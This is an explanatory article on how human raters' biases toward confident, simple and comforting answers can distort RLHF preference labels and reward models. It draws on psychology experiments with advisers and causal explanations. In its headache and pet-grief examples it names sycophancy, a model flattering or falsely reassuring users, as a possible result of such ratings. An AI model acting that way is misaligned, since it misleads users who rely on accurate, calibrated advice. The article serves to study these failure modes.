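# Human cognitive biases in preference labels: how confidence, simplicity and reassurance distort expert and lay ratings

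## What preference labels are and how raters can err

A preference label records a person's judgment that one answer is better than another, or the score they gave an answer. Companies that build language models collect large numbers of these labels to train and compare models. A rater is anyone who supplies such a judgment, whether a paid annotator, a user, a patient or a specialist.

Psychologists and medical researchers have long studied whether people rate confident, simple or comforting advice above advice that is accurate and explicit about uncertainty. The question now also matters for AI, because a model that learns from people's ratings may also learn the errors in those ratings.

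### From a comparison to a changed model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to the same request, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one label, which records which answer the contractor ranked higher, so a ranking of four answers gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36.

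Developers then use the labels to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The model takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. A standard formula converts the difference between two answers' numbers into the chance that a rater would pick one over the other.

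In the last step, the language model writes answers to further requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. No person needs to read the answers at this stage because the reward model stands in for the raters. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the reward model predicts what raters like.

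A preference label carries little information. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown. Both may be wrong. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model. The label also omits the reason for the choice, so a rater who picked an answer because it was accurate leaves the same record as one who picked it because it sounded sure.

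Developers also use signals other than human preference. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model applies one by one (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Companies also mix signals. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its rewards take into account factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

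AI developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers hired through data platforms who help with "preference selection". It is hard for outsiders to tell how much these workers' choices affect the newest models. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels is unknown, and no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

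### Who the raters are and what they cannot do

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. These labelers had not written most of the requests, so they had to infer what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

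Users also rate answers, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers side by side. They know what they meant by their questions, which a contractor can only guess. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether it is right.

Specialists can catch more mistakes, but they are expensive. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments from practising lawyers for their legal dataset and valued the lawyers' time at roughly $48,500.

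Most raters cannot check every fact. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reported that people who compared chatbot answers for Google had from 60 seconds to several minutes per task. Some said they were guessing, particularly on technical subjects. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said contractors were told they should no longer skip requests outside their expertise. Both are press accounts of one company at particular times, and conditions elsewhere may be better.

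*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards speed, and that raters may lack information they need. Some answers are too hard for raters to judge even with plenty of time.

Raters also usually can't wait for the outcome. Someone who scores medical advice, for example, will not find out how the patient fared. They have to go by the text, including how confident it sounds, how easy it is to read and how it makes them feel.

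### A headache, and two answers

Suppose a user writes that she has had a headache for two weeks and asks what is causing it.

Answer A tells her that it is certainly tension and that it will pass with rest.

According to Answer B, tension is the most likely cause, in roughly 85 cases out of 100, but she should see a doctor promptly if the pain becomes sudden and severe, she develops a fever with a stiff neck, or she notices weakness or trouble speaking.

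The figure of 85 is invented for this example, but suppose it is right. B is then the better answer, because it includes the same best guess as A, along with how far to trust that guess and what would change the advice. At least three features of A could still lead a hurried rater to choose it.

One reason a rater might prefer answer A is that it sounds confident. Psychologists use the term confidence heuristic for the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. The habit works when the people who know more also sound surer. Raters are also often right to prefer firm answers. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure, but", and hedging on settled facts makes an answer worse. Anthropic, in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy or placate people as a breach of honesty.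 The rater errs only when he rewards more certainty than the evidence supports.

B expresses uncertainty by giving odds for the event. It could instead have opened with "I'm not sure, but it might be tension", which expresses self-doubt and gives the user no estimate to work with. A rater could easily penalize self-doubt but accept stated odds, so evidence about how raters treat one does not establish how they treat the other.

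A is also simpler, since it names only one cause. A simplicity preference means rating an explanation higher because it has fewer causes or is easier to follow, beyond what the evidence warrants. Ease of reading can be a fair reason to prefer an answer, because a person in pain has to be able to take in the advice. If B had buried its warning signs in the sixth paragraph, a rater could fairly mark it down. But it would be unfair to credit A for being short when it is short because it left out the stiff neck.

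Relief can also sway a rater, since A removes a fear that B leaves partly in place. Emotional satisfaction is the comfort, hope or validation that an answer gives, whether or not it is correct. A kind answer can also be accurate. Anthropic's constitution discusses someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. It advises against claiming that nothing could have been done, but the model can point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. A rater can reasonably prefer that reply to a blunt "yes", but would be wrong to prefer the false "no". Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users at the expense of accuracy, and ratings that reward false comfort are one possible cause.

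A rating is wrong only relative to a standard. The true quality of an answer is how good it is by the standard the rating is meant to measure, such as accuracy or benefit to the user. If a company asks which answer people enjoy more, a vote for answer A may be a good label, but the company would be wrong to treat that vote as evidence about medical soundness.

Raters can interpret even an apparently clear instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Their choices will differ because they are judging different qualities.

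### Calibration

A lacks calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. An adviser who makes 100 claims and says she is 70% sure of each is well calibrated if 70 turn out true. If she called all 100 certain and the same 70 turned out true, she would know just as much, but her confidence would exceed her accuracy by 30 percentage points. She would be underconfident if she said she was 70% sure of each claim and 95 of the 100 turned out true.

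Good calibration alone does not make advice useful. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the result. It is still reasonable to expect advisers to be calibrated, and under Anthropic's constitution Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

Calibration is hard for a rater to judge because it is a property of many claims taken together, and he sees one answer at a time. If 100 users describe the same headache, A is right for 85 of them and wrong for 15, but it is worded with the same certainty for all 100. Even a rater who could wait for the diagnosis would learn in 85 cases that A had been correct, and B's warnings might then seem unnecessary. The harm from A falls on the other 15 users, some of whom needed a doctor.

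### Random error, systematic error and honest disagreement

Suppose 1,000 raters compare answers A and B, and B is better. If 700 of them see this and the other 300 are too tired to read and choose at random, B gets about 850 votes. The careless votes are random errors, equally likely to favour either answer, so with enough raters the majority still picks the better one.

In another version, everybody reads both answers, but 600 people mistake A's certainty for knowledge, so A wins. Asking another 10,000 similar people would only give a more precise estimate of the share who choose A, which is about 60%. This is systematic error. It pushes raters in the same direction, so collecting more ratings does not remove it.

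Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that rater errors average out as more labels are collected if they are independent and centred on a stable judgment. Errors that persistently push one way can survive, even if no rater has influenced another. The paper suggests the strain of annotation work as a cause of such errors, a hypothesis still to be tested, but the reasoning about averages applies whatever the cause.

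Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they all relied on the same surface cue. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which indicates how consistent their labels were but is little evidence that the labels tracked quality.

Asking the same person twice has a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to find raters who have no stable preference and are just filling in the form. A rater who always prefers the more certain-sounding answer would pass that check. To detect this bias, a researcher has to keep an answer's content fixed and vary only how certain it sounds.

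Raters can disagree without either being wrong. Two raters may both understand the headache answers and still differ about what a frightened person should hear first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may want a cautious answer where safety is at stake but dislike the same caution in casual conversation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, differences in interpretation and differences in values among the sources of such disagreement.

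Even experts disagree in their ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents disagreement among experts in AI safety testing for mental health and attributes it to differing frameworks and norms. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call to study the people whose answers train AI, predicts that some disagreements will persist even among people who have had every chance to reflect.

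The right remedy depends on which of these a developer is facing. More labels help against random error. If raters read "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, and if they hold different values, a single score may be the wrong thing to aim for. Systematic error needs an outside check on quality, because the ratings alone will not reveal it. The categories overlap in practice, and a rater who votes for A may be both rushed and sincerely committed to reassurance. In the headache case, an appeal to values could justify a gentler version of B, but it could not make "certainly" true.

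Two questions still need evidence: whether people prefer the confident, simple or comforting answer even when it is the worse one, and whether training passes that preference on to the model. Raters could have this bias without the model learning it, since other reward signals may outweigh the bias in the labels. A model can also pick up a confident tone from the text it learned from before anyone rated its answers, so an overconfident chatbot doesn't prove that raters caused the overconfidence.

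## Experiments on advice: when people reward confidence

Psychologists studied the appeal of confident advice well before developers trained chatbots on human ratings. In most of their experiments, participants receive a forecast or an estimate from an adviser, often a fictional one. They then rate the adviser, choose between two advisers, or decide how far to follow the advice. Because the experimenters write or select the advice, they can vary its tone separately from its accuracy.

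### Two advisers and 24 stocks

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, the other overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the overconfident adviser predicted the same direction for every stock, but with 15 percentage points more confidence, so a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. Both advisers were therefore right about the same 18 of the 24 stocks, and the students got feedback on how the advisers had done.

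In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. In the second and third experiments, his confidence also made him seem more knowledgeable. In the third, it led students to credit him with more correct judgments, although the two advisers had the same score.

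Price and Stone explained these results with the confidence heuristic, but they also raised the possibility that the students found the bolder forecasts easier to tell apart.

A simplified example shows how that could favour the wrong adviser. Suppose both advisers are right on 18 of 24 stocks, but the moderate one always states 75% confidence and the overconfident one always states 90%. The overconfident adviser's figure is 15 points closer to the outcome on those 18 stocks and 15 points further away on the other six. A student who asks after each stock which adviser came closer will pick the overconfident one 18 times and the moderate one six times.

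Forecasters often use a stricter rule that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which penalizes large misses more heavily. The moderate adviser does better under that rule, with an average penalty of 0.1875 against 0.21. The student in this example assumed nothing about who knows more and looked at every result. He still picked the worse-calibrated adviser because he judged the forecasts one at a time, which is also how raters judge answers.

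### A market for advice

Price and Stone's advisers were scripted characters, so the students' preferences could not affect the advice. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied advisers who had to sell their advice.

Moore had presented the work in 2009, and two accounts from that year describe the set-up. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Each adviser assigned percentages to weight ranges. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives the example of a cautious adviser who might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on the range to either side, and a bolder one who might put 100% on a single range. Before choosing, buyers saw the percentages but not which weight ranges they referred to, so they could judge advisers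 only by their confidence and by what they remembered of earlier rounds.

The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisers made their advice increasingly precise, but it did not become more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this, according to New Scientist's report, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Advice did not become increasingly precise when buyers faced a single adviser and only had to decide whether to buy.

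The published paper covers three studies. Advisers were overconfident with or without competitors, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when they differed in quality and buyers might have been expected to look for more than confidence. Van Zant (2021) calls it strategic overconfidence when advisers purposely express more confidence than people show when they decide in private.

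The market resembles RLHF in that buyers' choices shaped later advice. A side-by-side comparison of two answers also looks more like the four-adviser market than the single-seller version. But the resemblance is loose, because buyers could not read the advice until they had paid for it, whereas a rater can read both answers before choosing.

### Why trusting confidence often works

Moore himself said that following the most confident person often makes sense, because precision and expertise tend to go together. Thomas and McFadyen had worked out the game theory behind this in the 1990s. Suppose two friends must agree on a restaurant, and only one of them has heard anything about the options. If each speaks as confidently as their evidence warrants, and the less confident one defers, they will pick the restaurant the better-informed friend would have chosen, without having to discuss the evidence.

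*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether knowledge makes people confident and whether their confidence then persuades others. The first experiment put 56 students into pairs. Both partners looked at the same nine photographs of suspects. One partner also had a good computer-made likeness of the culprit, and the other had a poor one. They could talk for up to two minutes but could not show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

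Partners with the good likeness were more confident, averaging about 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 57 for those with the poor likeness. They persuaded their partner to choose the culprit in 61% of trials. The partner with the poor likeness prevailed in 32%, and in the rest they disagreed. In a pilot study, people who had the poor likeness and no partner picked the culprit only 7% of the time, so deferring helped them a great deal. Those with the good likeness did slightly worse after a discussion, finding the culprit in 66% of trials compared with 73% alone.

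A second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes that participants had to match for size. The better-informed partner now prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. In a third experiment, the effects were similar whether partners spoke face to face or typed instant messages. Pulford and colleagues had expected the face-to-face pairs to do better, since they could also use tone and expression. Words alone were apparently enough, which makes the result more relevant to people who judge written answers.

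These experiments varied the evidence, which in turn affected confidence, so the more confident partner usually had better reasons too. Pairs in the face task spent much of their time discussing ears and eyebrows, and those details probably accounted for some of the persuasion. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of a confident tone.

The heuristic also depends on people generally expressing confidence in proportion to what they know, and on both parties wanting the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount his confidence. Someone rating a chatbot's answer also can't assume that its confidence reflects its knowledge, because a model can write "certainly" whether or not it has grounds to.

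### When people can check accuracy

Sah and colleagues tested how people judge advisers whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy. In their first study, 184 participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. Each received advice from one fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser claimed either 95% or 30% confidence on average and, independently of that, was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs, and at the end they rated the adviser's credibility on statements about trust, competence and reliability.

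Participants rated accurate advisers as more credible if they had sounded confident (4.00 on average) than if they had sounded unsure (3.67). When advisers turned out to be wrong, participants rated the confident ones as less credible (2.23) than the unsure ones (2.84).

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. One group got free feedback after each photograph, another got none, and a third group could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect guess earned only two. The table compares confident with unsure advisers in each group, averaging over accurate and inaccurate ones. The last column shows how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 1 means they adopted it fully.

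| Feedback | Credibility: confident vs unsure | Movement towards advice: confident vs unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 vs 3.62 (not significant) | 0.72 vs 0.63 (not significant) |
| None | 3.54 vs 3.20 | 0.93 vs 0.60 |
| For sale | no significant difference | 0.77 vs 0.54 |

When feedback was free, participants penalized inaccurate advisers for being confident, as in the first study, though the overall averages do not show this. Inaccurate advisers scored 2.39 if they had been confident and 2.98 if they had been unsure. Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and confidence determined both how they rated an adviser and how far they followed the advice.

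The group that could buy feedback took up only about 22% of the offers. About 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. In this group, confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and also made people less likely to check whether the advice was good.

Most raters fall somewhere between the second and third groups. They rarely learn how the advice turned out, and checking a claim takes time. If they behave like Sah's participants, they will check least when an answer sounds most certain, even if it is wrong.

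The results also suggest that confidence may have only a modest effect on ratings. A preference label is a stated judgment, so the credibility column matches it more closely than the last column does. Without feedback, confidence raised credibility by about a third of a point. When people could buy feedback, confidence had no significant effect on credibility, though it still influenced their guesses. A third of a point could still decide many votes between two answers of similar quality.

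Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they had feedback. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students apparently had no money at stake and did not have to make their own forecasts, so they may have paid less attention to accuracy. Their two advisers were also right equally often, and an exaggeration of 15 points is much harder to notice than the gap between 30% and 95%. This last explanation is the most worrying for AI, because it would mean that mild overconfidence can persist even when raters see the outcomes.

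### Self-doubt and stated odds

The strongest evidence against a general preference for certain advice comes from Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to separate how confident the adviser sounds from how certain the advice is, which earlier work had often conflated. For example, an adviser can confidently say that a team has a 57% chance of winning.

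In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. The advice drew on betting-market data, so it was always good. Participants rated how persuasive it was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table shows how they rated various wordings relative to a plain prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game". It combines details from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

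| Wording | Rating relative to a plain prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| "…are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "…will probably win" | Lower |
| A range of points in place of a single number | No lower |

The last two studies asked people to choose between advisers. When one adviser made plain predictions and the other gave approximate odds, more than 80% chose the one who gave odds, whichever position he was in.

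The results divide fairly well between advisers expressing doubt about themselves and advisers stating the odds in the game. Løhre (2020) draws a related distinction between uncertainty that people attribute to internal factors, such as lack of knowledge, and to external ones, such as chance. Expressing the first kind can make an adviser look ignorant, whereas the second kind would leave anyone uncertain. Grammar may matter even when the speaker has no doubts. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (2024), published in *Cognition*, reports that "I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain".

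The word "probably" does not fit this division. Like "more likely", it describes the game, yet participants marked it down and accepted "more likely". Perhaps they hear "probably" as a hedge because people so often use it as one. Whatever the reason, a developer could not assume that raters will accept any uncertain wording that avoids the first person.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Price and Stone, because the two papers made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave odds, and students preferred the one whose odds were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared odds with flat predictions, and participants liked the odds at least as much. People could easily prefer more extreme odds and still like odds at least as much as flat predictions. One of the 2018 studies suggests this, since participants' preference for odds over a flat prediction was greater when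 the stated probability was higher.

In the previous section's headache example, the better answer gave tension as the cause in about 85 cases out of 100. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that raters might well choose that wording over "certainly". But Price and Stone's results suggest they might like 95 out of 100 even better, although 85 was the right figure, so a rater who rewards numerical odds isn't necessarily rewarding calibration.

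#### Do people follow advice that comes with a range?

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people act on advice, which is different from whether they like it. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half or more of them also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer. For example, a participant might read that two football teams would most likely score 45 points in total, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advised one, with a bonus for accuracy.

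In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of them. In the remaining study, people followed the advice slightly less when it had an interval (49.6% against 50.6%), a difference well within chance variation. The typical gain in the sports studies was about three percentage points. People mostly kept their own predictions with or without an interval.

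These results are strong evidence against the idea that people punish any admission of uncertainty. However, they come mostly from sports, where fans know that upsets happen. The economist who discussed the earlier paper found it odd that people would prefer 95% certainty to 100%, and wondered whether predictions made with complete certainty lacked credibility. If so, stated odds might do worse on questions where people expect a firm answer, such as the date of a treaty.

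One of the 2023 studies partly answers this objection. Its 1,959 participants estimated how many of 100 earlier survey respondents had given particular answers, such as preferring politics to sports. Those answers were already fixed, so only the adviser's knowledge was uncertain. People chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time when it stood alone and about 41% of the time when it came with an interval, one of the larger gains in the series. Intervals with 75% and 95% confidence had almost the same effect. Still, most readers would expect an estimate of other people's opinions to be rough, and they may not expect that of an answer about a treaty.

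The studies also showed that an interval can make bad advice more persuasive. In one of the baseball studies, a human adviser's guesses were random numbers within a plausible range, and participants' own guesses were better. They still followed the adviser 35.4% of the time when he supplied an interval and 31.1% when he didn't. In another study, people followed good advice more than random advice, but the interval's effect did not differ detectably between the two. A range may make a guess look carefully worked out. Raters who learned to reward ranges could therefore reward them even when the guess is bad, much as other raters reward a sure tone.

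### Who takes confidence for expertise

The averages in these experiments may also hide opposite reactions. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers that people can avoid by stopping to think. Participants who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert. The pattern appeared whether people evaluated a single forecaster or chose between forecasters, in areas including finance, product performance and sports.

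The difference between the two groups disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome really was close to certain, so the reflective participants did not simply dislike confidence. They seem to have compared the forecaster's confidence with how predictable the situation was, which is sensible if one can't check the forecast itself. But this requires some knowledge of the subject, and a rater who knows little about headaches has no obvious way to tell that "certainly" is too strong.

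Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. This and the earlier finding can both be right, because enjoying thinking and resisting a tempting wrong answer are different traits. Together, though, they make it hard to predict how a given group of raters will behave, so they don't show that companies should hire thoughtful raters.

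People's ideas about expertise may also be easy to shift. An article in Scientific American describes an experiment with 240 managers who had hiring experience. Each watched a short video and then reviewed an application from a candidate who seemed either highly confident or open about their limitations. The videos could change how expert the managers thought the candidate was. The researchers don't yet know whether these changes can last for weeks or months.

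Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could even seem more expert with lower average confidence, provided it varied more. This variation is a better cue than confidence alone, because someone who knows which of his claims are shaky will not sound equally sure of them all. But a rater who compares two answers to one question can rarely use it.

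### From choosing an adviser to rating a text

A preference label is a judgment of a piece of writing, and none of these experiments collected quite that. People choose an adviser partly for the advice they expect to get later. When they follow advice, they are deciding what their own guess should be, and they can follow advice they think little of if they have nothing better. Sah and colleagues measured both credibility and persuasion and found them only loosely correlated (0.44 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). The 2023 results on confidence intervals are therefore weak evidence about how people would rate the same advice, however large the samples. The 2018 ratings are closer to preference labels, but participants were rating a single sentence about a game.

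The advice in these experiments also contained much less information than a chatbot's answer. Someone who reads that an adviser is 95% sure of a weight range has almost nothing else to judge by. A rater who reads four paragraphs on headaches may notice a contradiction or a missing warning, and might then give less weight to the tone. But long answers could also make the bias worse, since a writer can express doubt in one sentence and give odds in the next, and the experiments don't show which a rater would remember when voting.

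These experiments also don't establish how much accuracy people would give up for confidence. Price and Stone's advisers were right equally often, and Gaertig and Simmons compared different wordings of equally good advice. Those designs are right for testing whether wording matters, but a developer also needs to know how often raters would prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Sah's second study comes closest to showing this, because people without feedback rated accurate and inaccurate advisers alike. But those people had no way to tell which advisers were accurate, while a rater reading a full answer usually has some way to judge.

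Finally, most participants were students or online workers with a small bonus at stake. Patients may react differently to a doctor's doubt than baseball fans do to odds on the Cubs, and we can only learn whether paid annotators rate hedged answers lower by examining their labels.

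## Experiments on explanations: when people reward simplicity

Raters may also choose an answer because it is simple, meaning either that it names few causes or that it is easy to read. These qualities don't always go together. "Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is causing your headaches" names one cause in difficult words, while "You slept badly and drank too much coffee" names two in easy ones. Psychologists have mostly studied the two qualities in separate experiments.

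### One disease or two

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports the best-known experiments on the number of causes. Students acted as doctors for an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two other diseases caused one symptom each, and nothing else was known to cause either. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying. Because the diseases were fictional, the students could not rely on knowledge of real ones.

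When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That isn't necessarily a bias, because if all three diseases are rare and about equally common, an alien is far more likely to have one than two. Of the students, 39% gave a reason of this kind.

Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the number affected by each of the other two varied from 50 to more than 600. For example, if two independent diseases affect 268 and 280 of the 750 aliens, about 100 aliens should have both, twice as many as have the single disease. Each student saw only one set of numbers and had to work out without help how many aliens would have both diseases.

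In a third experiment, 108 students had to learn the disease frequencies by watching screens of aliens who had tested positive or negative for each disease, rather than by reading numbers. The table shows how many students chose the single disease in the four conditions that both experiments shared.

| Likelihood of the pair relative to the single disease | Chose the single disease: written numbers | Chose the single disease: screens of aliens |
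|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly more likely (10 to 9) | 89% | 59% |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% | 41% |

Fewer students chose the single disease as the pair became more likely. Lombrozo estimated that the group with written numbers adjusted for them roughly as much as they should, but started out favoring the single disease by about four to one, so the pair had to be about four times as likely before the group would split evenly. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much of this preference. About 69% of these students correctly solved a similar probability problem on the next page, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

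Choosing the single disease also seems to have distorted what students remembered. In the third experiment, when the pair was twice as likely, students who chose the single disease guessed on average that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair guessed 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

#### The same problem with human numbers

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. A rare disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 causes both. Two common diseases, which each affect 1 person in 20, each cause a different one of the symptoms. If the common diseases are independent, the chance of having both is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, which is 2.5 times the chance of having the rare disease. If nothing else causes these symptoms, there is about a 71% chance that the patient has the two common diseases.

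A group that leans four to one towards single causes would still favour the rare disease by 4 to 2.5, so about 62 in 100 people would choose it even though it is probably the wrong diagnosis.

The calculation depends on the diseases being independent. If one protected against the other, so that only 1 person in 2,000 had both, the rare disease would be the better explanation. Lombrozo asked 20 students whether having one disease makes another more or less likely, and they split evenly.

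Lombrozo's last experiment tested two ways to weaken the preference, using a case where the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. With the original wording, 61% of students had chosen the single disease. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% did. When she asked for the "most likely" explanation rather than the most satisfying one, 46% did, which was not significantly different from 61%. With only 48 students, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the second change. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on telling raters to judge probability if the raters have to work out the probability themselves.

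### Why one cause appeals

Preferring explanations with fewer causes can be a good habit. A complicated explanation has more ways to fit the facts, including noise, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people's choices between explanations of uncertain data matched statistical theories that penalize this kind of flexibility. But people kept the preference even when it led them to do worse.

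*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 participants, in which people relied on simplicity more when trying to be accurate than when trying to be efficient. Those who used it were slower and more often right. They generally combined it with information about probability. Relying on simplicity therefore doesn't seem to be just a way of saving effort.

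Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, proposed that the habit can still go wrong because people overlook causes that an explanation says are absent. Suppose three independent conditions are each present in 80% of people. Condition A causes both of someone's symptoms, while B and C cause one each. "A" is true of 80% of people and "B and C" of 64%, so A looks better. But if the explanations are "A, without B or C" and "B and C, without A", their probabilities are 3.2% (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 12.8% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The pair is now four times as likely, because having only one of three such common conditions is unusual.

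Three studies with 982 participants supported this account, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* (2025). People made the error less often when the researchers drew attention to the absent causes. The error matters mainly when causes are common. If the diseases are rare, almost everyone lacks the other two anyway, so ignoring their absence does little harm.

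*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a newer preprint, raises a more basic doubt. The bias towards one cause disappeared when the researchers described the two-cause explanation in a way that was easier to understand, or when participants had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes had not changed. The researchers also dispute Lombrozo's idea of a head start. When participants estimated how likely the explanations were before considering the symptoms, mathematical errors led them to overestimate the likelihood of the complex one. If this is right, people in the alien experiments may have avoided the two-cause explanation because it was hard to think about, and a clearly written answer with two causes might not be at a disadvantage.

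### When people want more causes

People can prefer more complex explanations when the questions are about the real world. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes experiments that Zemla and colleagues ran in 2017. One question was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third combined all of these reasons. Participants preferred combined answers like the third. They also gave higher ratings to more complex explanations taken from Reddit and similar sites.

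This contradicts Lombrozo less directly than it may seem to, because her students chose between rival diagnoses, either one disease or two different ones. The reasons in the Chinese example can all be true together, and someone who picks the combined answer may want a fuller account. But each added reason is another claim that could be false, so the combined answer can't be more likely to be entirely correct than any one of its parts.

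The preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes relate to the effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements in a study of 544 adults. Participants preferred simplicity most strongly when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in the alien experiments. The preference was modest when one cause competed with two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and in the third arrangement participants preferred the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, suggest that people might lean either way because simple explanations are generally more probable at the outset, but complex ones often account for the data better.

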